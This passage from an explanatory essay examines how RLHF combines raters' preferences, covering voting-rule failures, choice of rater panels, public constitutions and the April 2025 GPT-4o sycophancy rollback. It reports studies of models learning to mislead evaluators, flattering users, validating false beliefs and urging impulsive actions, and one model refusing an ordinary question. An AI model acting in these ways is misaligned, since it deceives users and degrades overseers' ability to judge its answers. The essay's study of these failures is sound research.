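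B has some claim to win, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 percent rank A last. Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and Halpern and colleagues report the usual criticism that it can therefore favour bland ones. A developer might reasonably want a compromise, but should choose it deliberately. Many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. The training then follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats, and A wins instead.

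The outcome also depends on which answers the raters see. In the example, B's advantage comes entirely from beating C. By the theorem, A would score highest if C made up less than a fifth of the comparison pool, even though no rater had changed their mind. Language models often produce many rewordings of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies in the pool, but the developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

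### When everyone agrees and the score does not

Borda's rule can rank an answer below one that most raters consider worse. But if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher, because it has the higher average win rate. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when a reward model has to compute its scores from an answer's features.

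Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, go through the counterexample, which is easier to follow with invented labels. Suppose the reward model describes each answer by its detail and its warmth, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. Two-thirds of raters value detail and warmth equally. The other third want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. They compare these answers:

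| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks them a, b, c and the smaller group c, b, a. Every pair therefore splits two to one, and the best fit spaces the scores evenly. The step from b to a adds one unit of detail, while the step from c to b adds one unit of detail and one of warmth. Because the scores are evenly spaced, both steps must be worth the same, so warmth must have a weight of zero.

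Now add an answer that is almost the same as c, with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth. Both groups prefer it to c. The reward model counts only detail, so it gives the new answer a lower score. (The proof gives each of the original answers a near-twin, so that the additions barely disturb the fit.)

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including more complicated formulas and small neural networks. They also found conditions under which the simple weighted-sum model respects unanimity, but these require unusually even data, with comparisons spread uniformly across all directions in which answers can differ. Even under these conditions, the model can go against a majority.

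*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a drawback of more flexible reward models. A model that can tell more answers apart also encounters more cycles in raters' preferences, where most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can match all three preferences, even though each rater may be perfectly consistent. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

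These proofs show that failures are possible but don't show that they are common. When there are many raters, they rarely all agree on a close comparison anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. An answer could then receive a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### How much worse off users can be

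Developers may care more about users' average satisfaction than about voting principles. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this satisfaction by giving each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users' average utility could have been twice as high.

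Utility gets lost because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60 percent of users slightly prefer A, with utilities of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The other 40 percent strongly prefer B, with utilities of 1 for B and 0 for A. Most users prefer A, but average utility is 0.30 for A and 0.64 for B.

Whether the comparisons reveal this depends on how consistently people choose, which Gölz and colleagues represent by a number β that multiplies the utility difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. At β = 5, people with a slight preference often pick the other answer. Only 62 percent of the first group choose A, while nearly all the second group choose B, so B wins 62 percent of the comparisons. At β = 50, 99 percent of the first group choose A, which wins 60 percent overall. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answer A, and users get less than half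 the utility they could have had. Inconsistent choices help here because people choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker.

No method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with Nash learning, which trains a model without scores to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any rival model. If raters' preferences form a cycle, Nash learning produces a mixture of the answers.

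| | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model free to change completely | Between about β and a multiple of β² | About β/2 |
| Model must stay near its starting point | Can grow exponentially with β | About β/2 |

The lower row is closer to practice, since developers penalise drift. DPO behaves like RLHF in this analysis, so dropping the reward model does not help.

Average utility is a debatable goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that society should maximise the sum of individual utilities, given a few widely accepted assumptions about rational choice. Halpern and colleagues give a case where some people would disagree. One answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

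A single comparison from each rater cannot support that choice, because an indifferent public and a deeply divided one can both split 50–50. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough under some conditions, because they show which preferences go together. OpenAI's contractors gave far more, since each ranked at least four answers at a time. But the reward model received only the prompt and the answers, with no record of who ranked them.

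### Replies in defence of RLHF

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues offered one explanation for why RLHF has worked so well even though pooling raters' judgements can go so wrong. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, RLHF does respect majority preferences if only one rater labels each comparison, which was mostly the case for InstructGPT.

When only one rater compares a pair, the data records only that rater's choice, which may differ from what most raters would choose. In the A, B, C example, the one person who compares A with B has a 40 percent chance of being in the minority. The reward model also learns from thousands of similar prompts with different raters, so disagreement that doesn't show up in any single pair may still affect the scores.

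The reply on distortion is stronger, and Haghtalab, who helped raise the concern, co-wrote it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues trace the exponential losses to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the model tends to give before RLHF. If the two sets of answers match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best any method can do, apart from a constant factor. They conclude that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but that the loss stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

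InstructGPT came close to meeting this condition. Most of its comparisons involved answers from models trained on the contractors' sample answers. OpenAI started the final training from such a model and penalised drift away from it. A developer that reuses old comparisons, or buys comparisons of another company's answers, is at greater risk of not meeting the condition. The result also concerns only average utility, and a method can do well on that measure while still overriding a majority.

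Other researchers accept that training involves a voting rule and want developers to choose that rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the penalty formula as an implicit rule for combining preferences. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the Bradley-Terry penalty with formulas that approximate Copeland's rule or Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. They tested the formulas on artificial data, and it is not yet known how well the formulas would work in a commercial chatbot.

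In the A, B, C example, Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule and Nash learning would all choose A, which satisfies the majority but gives 40 percent of people the answer they like least. No formula can settle whether that is better than choosing B. Ouyang and colleagues raised a similar point in 2022, suggesting that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgements of raters from that group should perhaps count for more.

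### Answers that raters cannot judge

All these methods start from raters' preferences, and raters can prefer an answer because they missed its flaws. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, though contractors sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. They also could not see how the person who wrote a prompt would use the answer.

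OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned as early as 2019 that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks in how people label. High ratings from the same pool of raters would then show only that the training had matched their ratings, not that the ratings measured anything worthwhile. This applies to InstructGPT's results too, since even the contractors who supplied no training data came from the same firms as those who did.

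In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. Training the model on human approval made it no better at the tasks, but people became more likely to accept its wrong answers. Nobody had set out to train a deceptive model. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, training rewards both equally, and sounding plausible may be easier to learn than being correct.

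*RLHS* (2025) found a similar gap in experiments with chatbots whose advice had consequences for the user. As standard RLHF training continued, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the benefit to users fell and eventually became negative. *RLHS* proposes collecting ratings after showing raters a simulation of the outcome. This reduced the problem, but the simulation has to predict the consequences correctly, which is harder for medical advice than for a purchase.

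Developers can also give raters an AI assistant. OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) reported that people working with this model found about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms. So the people helped mainly by rejecting bugs the model had invented.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues asked people to check factual claims with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence.

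## PRISM and public panels: choosing raters to represent a population

An assistant can help a rater who has missed a flaw, but it is less useful when two people read the same comment carefully and still disagree about whether it is offensive. In that case, the label depends on whom the developer asked.

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that common hate speech datasets, and the software trained on them, labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Raters were less likely to label such a tweet offensive when the researchers told them about the dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A developer who relied mainly on such raters would tend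 to build a filter that lets racist abuse through and blocks harmless posts.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much raters' backgrounds affect their judgements of requests to a chatbot. The researchers asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests, chosen to be mostly borderline, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the request explained 27 percent.

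Traits could never have explained most of the variation, because the requests differed so much. But these figures still matter for anyone who recruits raters by demographic group. Two people of the same age, sex and politics can disagree widely, so a panel that matches the census may not represent the population's range of opinion.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way for developers to choose openly whose judgement counts. It works as follows:

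1. The developer starts with a dataset that records who gave each label and something about each person.
2. A model learns to predict how each of those people would judge a new comment.
3. The developer allots the seats on a jury, for example by giving half of them to women.
4. For each new comment, the software repeatedly fills the seats with random people who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. The verdict is the median of those averages.

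In the earlier example, only the minority that the answer insults would call it harmful. If that minority holds two of the 12 jury seats, the jury finds the answer safe by ten votes to two. If it holds seven, the jury finds the answer harmful, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Coyne classes jury learning under authority because it gives people weight based on who they are. But a model predicts the jurors' votes on a new comment without consulting them, and they cannot object if it predicts wrongly. The developer also decides who sits on the jury and whether to follow its verdict, so a jury may fail Coyne's own conditions for authority.

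### Who rated the chatbots in PRISM

This method needs ratings linked to descriptions of the people who gave them, but developers rarely publish such data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected it from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them £9 an hour. They aimed for 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop countries with many Prolific workers from dominating the sample.

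Each participant filled in a survey and then held about six conversations with chatbots in late 2023. Two were about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

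OpenAI had given its InstructGPT contractors instructions on what made a good answer, but Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave their participants none. Unlike a comparison, the slider recorded how strongly someone preferred one reply to another. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

Participants largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model aligning with their values at only 54 on average, and their answers varied widely. Participants' preferences also differed when they had asked the same question, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

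The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, and most regions included only a few countries.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if some of the participants chose one model for everybody. Larger representative groups generally made better choices than smaller ones. When only men chose, other people tended to be worse off. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the US sample was higher than when a representative 100 chose, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel, even though it left non-white participants worse off.

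Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's top choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside other models. Better sampling cannot remove that disagreement. PRISM's sample also had clear gaps, since everyone spoke English and it leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

### Training on a panel drawn by lot

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to test whether training on a more representative group of raters changes a model's behaviour. They chose the group by sortition, the drawing of lots used to choose members of citizens' assemblies. A simple random draw would have reproduced PRISM's imbalances, so they set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet every quota to within 10 percent had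 145 members.

Many different panels of 145 would have met the quotas. The software set up a lottery among them that made the least likely person's chance of selection as large as possible, then the next least likely person's, and so on. For the "hard panel", the researchers drew one panel from this lottery and trained a model only on its members' preferences. For the "soft panel", they kept everybody's preferences but weighted each person by their chance of selection in the lottery.

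Suppose a pool has eight men and two women, and a panel needs two of each. Both women are certain to get a seat, while each man has a one-in-four chance. The soft panel therefore gives each woman four times the weight of each man, so the two women together count as much as the eight men. Averaged over many draws, hard panels would give everyone these same weights.

Sana and colleagues trained small versions of Meta's Llama model on each set of preferences. They compared the models using 75 principles that members of the American public had helped to write in an earlier Anthropic project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted the principle.

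| Preferences used in training | Raters | Comparisons | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 1 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3 |
| Everyone, without weighting | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The order was the same for all three model sizes and under Borda's method and several other ways of combining the rankings. With the largest model, the hard panel's version beat the version trained on everyone 62 percent of the time, while the soft panel's version beat it only 52 percent.

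That gap is hard to explain by representation alone. The two panels aim at the same mix of people, so they should have done about equally well if only the mix mattered. The versions trained on the least data also did best. Every version went through the same number of training steps, so the hard panel's version was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-pool version twice.

Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by training the hard-panel and US-sample versions for fewer steps, so that these models changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only slightly. But they drew only one hard panel for the main test, and another draw might have done better or worse. The soft panel's small lead may also arise simply because both panel methods correct for the number of comparisons each person made, whereas the unweighted version lets prolific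 raters count for more.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Of its 145 members, 56 came from PRISM's US study and 27 from its UK study. Under the quotas, a British graduate could fill a seat meant for an American of the same age and religion. No member of the American public checked GPT-5.2's rankings.

### When a rating is not an opinion

Selecting raters fairly does not help if they have no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers train models on non-attitudes without noticing.

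One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Other inconsistent answers contain some information. One participant gave a score of 87, and later 54, to the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply looked balanced to this person on one occasion and evasive on the other. They call this a constructed preference, one that people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

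Most ratings were more consistent than these examples. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests that a researcher judged equivalent, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. Three pairs are too few to show how common the problem is in other data.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how much inconsistent raters affect the final labels. They repeatedly drew five people to rate each PluriHarms request and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. In their appendix, however, they report that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11 percent) changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and another 11 verdicts changed when only the less consistent half voted. The 18.6 percent figure seems to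 include both sets of changes.

Filtering out the less consistent raters could silence a point of view. They scored requests 13 points lower for harm on average, so a developer who dropped them would probably end up with a stricter chatbot. The filter would not remove an obvious social group, because age, sex, race and politics did little to predict who was inconsistent.

The way the researchers measured consistency makes this more worrying. They checked whether a person's scores varied less within a topic, such as self-harm, than across requests picked at random. But Li and colleagues had written the requests to range from harmless to dangerous. By this measure, someone who gives 95 to everything about self-harm looks more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for methods, although the second person may be the more careful judge. This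 may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

A fairer test is to show people the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items in between, and giving raters an "unsure" option. In their example, repeating 5 percent of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The developer could then discard contradictory answers and keep the rest of that person's ratings. This test cannot detect when two people each use "helpful" consistently but mean different things by it. No one has yet shown that such filtering produces a better model.

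The case for filtering also depends on what the ratings are for. If they are evidence about harm, an answer that changes at random adds no information. If the raters have authority, excluding the undecided is harder to justify, since elections count the votes of people who might have chosen differently a month later.

### Anthropic's public constitution

A developer can also ask the public to write rules, as Anthropic did in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned the results into a set of principles, or constitution, for Constitutional AI.

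A survey company selected 1,002 US adults to take part, matching the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. People qualified only if they had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this condition had produced many unusable answers. The sample therefore represented Americans who already took some interest in the subject.

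Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool for finding points of agreement in a large group. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, starting with 21 that the researchers supplied. After 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing or merging duplicates and dropping nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a change to the constitution could not give the model that ability.

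A simple vote would have let the larger camp decide everything. Polis looks for statements that every camp supports:

1. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike are close together.
2. It divides the map into opinion groups. Here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other.
3. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, and multiplies the shares together.

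The example below uses invented figures and assumes that one group is exactly twice the size of the other:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 40% | 73% | 0.36 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

X would win a simple vote, but Y gets the higher score because both groups like it. Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking scheme on the social network formerly called Twitter, uses a different formula for a similar purpose.

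Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed 85 percent support in each. This cutoff was only slightly above the median score of 0.70, because participants agreed about most things.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects a minority only if Polis identifies it as a group. Members of a small religious community who vote like everyone else on most statements will end up inside a larger group, which can outvote them on the issue that matters most to them. The method also drops statements that divide the groups, so it gives a model little guidance on the questions people disagree about. Participants did not say which principle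 should take priority when two conflict.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. In direct comparisons, paid raters found the two models about equally helpful and slightly preferred the one trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness.

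When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

The instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". For the experimental model, this was largely true, because the public's votes decided its principles, subject to the moderators' choices and some rewording. This fits Coyne's view that the exercise combined authority with evidence. But Anthropic still decided what went into Claude, its commercial model, and could use the votes as evidence or disregard them. It did take up one idea, announcing in March 2024 that the constitution for Claude 3 had a new principle on respect for disability rights and crediting this research.

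### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than write rules, so that it could compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had described pilot studies with around 1,000 people in February 2025. The main report, *Collective alignment* (2025), followed in August and covers about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English.

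OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four replies to each. Each participant ranked the replies to between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices, without having to read the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec.

People agreed with that model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The gaps were largest for political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore have little to do with the Model Spec.

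OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed, but the manual method would be hard to use with many more participants.

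OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decision. They adopted some proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. The reviewers considered risks that a person judging a single reply might not see, such as political persuasion aimed at huge numbers of people. Participants had also judged sexual content without having to weigh children's safety or users' emotional dependence. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change the document's highest-ranking rules.

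In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence, which could persuade OpenAI but not bind it. The company was fairly open about this, but it did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment and similar ways of gathering public views.

### Representation or expertise

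The reactor example shows the limits of asking a representative group. Most people do not know which details would help someone damage a reactor, so their average score is a poor measure of the danger. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking harm ratings on technical subjects against expert reviews.

But experts can be wrong about what other people find offensive or intrusive, and they have their own political views. In PRISM, an all-white panel chose well for the average participant but badly for non-white participants. More technical training for the panel might not have corrected this.

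A proportional sample can also be the wrong choice. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population would get two seats on a proportional panel of 100, and a random draw would leave it out about 13 percent of the time. If the aim is to discover how a chatbot could harm that group, the developer should recruit many more of its members. Coyne distinguishes diversity that helps reveal harms from the proportional representation a panel needs to speak for the public.

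There is also an argument for leaving some decisions with the company. Coyne points out that when designers keep control, it is clear who is responsible for the results.

Many decisions contain both kinds of question. Pharmacists can say whether a dose is dangerous, but their training does not settle how much risk an adult should be free to take. Citizens' assemblies deal with this by having a representative group hear from experts and discuss the issue before deciding. The panel that Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM did neither, since its members had rated replies on their own more than two years earlier. Participants in Anthropic's exercise voted without discussion, and those in OpenAI's ranked replies separately. Huang and colleagues suggest adding deliberation in future, and OpenAI says it would need more deliberation and expert input before making bigger changes.

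## GPT-4o in April 2025: training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down

ChatGPT's users rate replies more informally than panels do, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer to their own question, often without giving a reason. These ratings are easy to collect and come from real conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI used them to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear.

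When a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports the exchange in a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

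### How a second signal can reverse a score

OpenAI trains the model using several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Each signal has its own weight in the combined score.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

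An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks about the cereal café, and the model might give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.55. The thumbs signal scores them 0.40 and 0.80, and a third signal, for friendly tone, scores them 0.50 and 0.70. The last column uses the rule from the InstructGPT case, where an answer's probability is proportional to e^(k × score), with k = 50 and both answers equally likely at the start.

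| Weights (main / thumbs / tone) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0 / 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Under 0.1% |
| 80% / 20% / 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 80% / 0 / 20% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 82% |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one only when both new signals are included. Its lead is just 0.03, but training on these scores still teaches the model to flatter. A signal with a fairly small weight can also change which answer wins if its scores differ widely. The thumbs scores differ by 0.40 and the main scores by only 0.15, so even without the tone signal, a thumbs weight of about 27 percent would be enough to reverse the order.

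Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4o, because neither account gives the weights. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the employees who spoke to the Times gave a similar explanation. The second account is more tentative, with an "early assessment" that each change may have played a part. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much it mattered.

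### The testers and the users

OpenAI's engineers had produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

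OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before release, a step it called a "vibe check". Some thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

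OpenAI had good results from its standard tests and the A/B test, while some of its experts felt uneasy. The company sided with the users, but neither favourable result was good evidence about flattery. The standard tests did not measure sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks will probably earn them in a test too, so the A/B test repeated the bias of the new reward signal.

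The testers could advise against a release but not block it. At the time, a failed safety evaluation could stop a release, but a complaint about the model's personality could not. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed something its other measures had missed.

Giving every uneasy tester a veto would also block some harmless updates, because people who care about tone will object to them. A milder step would have been to run another test when the testers disagreed with the other results. A few hundred questions about bad business plans and mistaken beliefs might have shown what the testers had noticed.

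OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Its most vocal users complained at once. By Sunday the company had decided to reverse the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version dated from late March and had problems of its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the late March one, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

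### Why approval can favour flattery

Training can produce a lot of flattery even if people only slightly enjoy it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human preferences makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. It traces the bias through two stages.

The first stage is the reward model. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and raters compare answers that agree with answers that correct the mistake. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the raters' split into a difference in scores between the two answers. If the average difference favours agreement, the reward model will score agreeing answers higher on average, as long as the formula fits the raters' choices well.

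The reward model can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose agreement wins 60 percent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, a lead of 0.41 points in each. In the tenth pair, the agreeing answer gets only 1 percent of the votes, a deficit of 4.6 points. The average difference is then about −0.1 points, in favour of correction.

In the second stage, the developer trains the chatbot. Under light training pressure, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Under heavy pressure, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average. For example, say the model starts out agreeing half the time. Every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the most charming tenth score 3, for an average of 0.3. Light pressure (k = 0.5) reduces agreement to 45 percent. Heavy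 pressure (k = 3) raises it to 98 percent, although a developer who had checked only the averages would have expected less sycophancy.

The effect also depends on the model's starting habits. If it almost never endorses the false belief, training has little to amplify.

To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic answers, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made the result more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

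Thumbs data may be worse than the comparisons OpenAI paid contractors to make for InstructGPT. The contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts. Users who click a thumb are rating answers to their own prompts, and may like an answer because it repeats what they already believe. Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be strongest when the same person asks and rates, but they have not tested this.

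As a remedy, they also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it already was. In the example above, with k = 3, a penalty of 1.23 points would bring agreement back down to 50 percent. To apply the penalty, a developer would need software that reliably detects when an answer endorses a false belief, even if the user only hints at that belief.

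### Disagreement over the cause

Models may acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages in the training of three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions, using three tests that covered factual questions, opinions and personal advice. Before any preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and sample answers, their scores were at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when one model's developers rewarded it for answers that a computer could check.

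This seems to conflict with the usual claim, which Shapira and colleagues repeat, that sycophancy often grows during preference training. It fits better with their mathematics, in which sycophancy can rise or fall. However, larger commercial models wrote many of the sample answers. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so the small ones may have picked up habits that began with human raters, a possibility Yang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out. They also did not study models that learned from the clicks of their own users, so their result does not refute OpenAI's explanation.

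Agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. It first examined three public datasets of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

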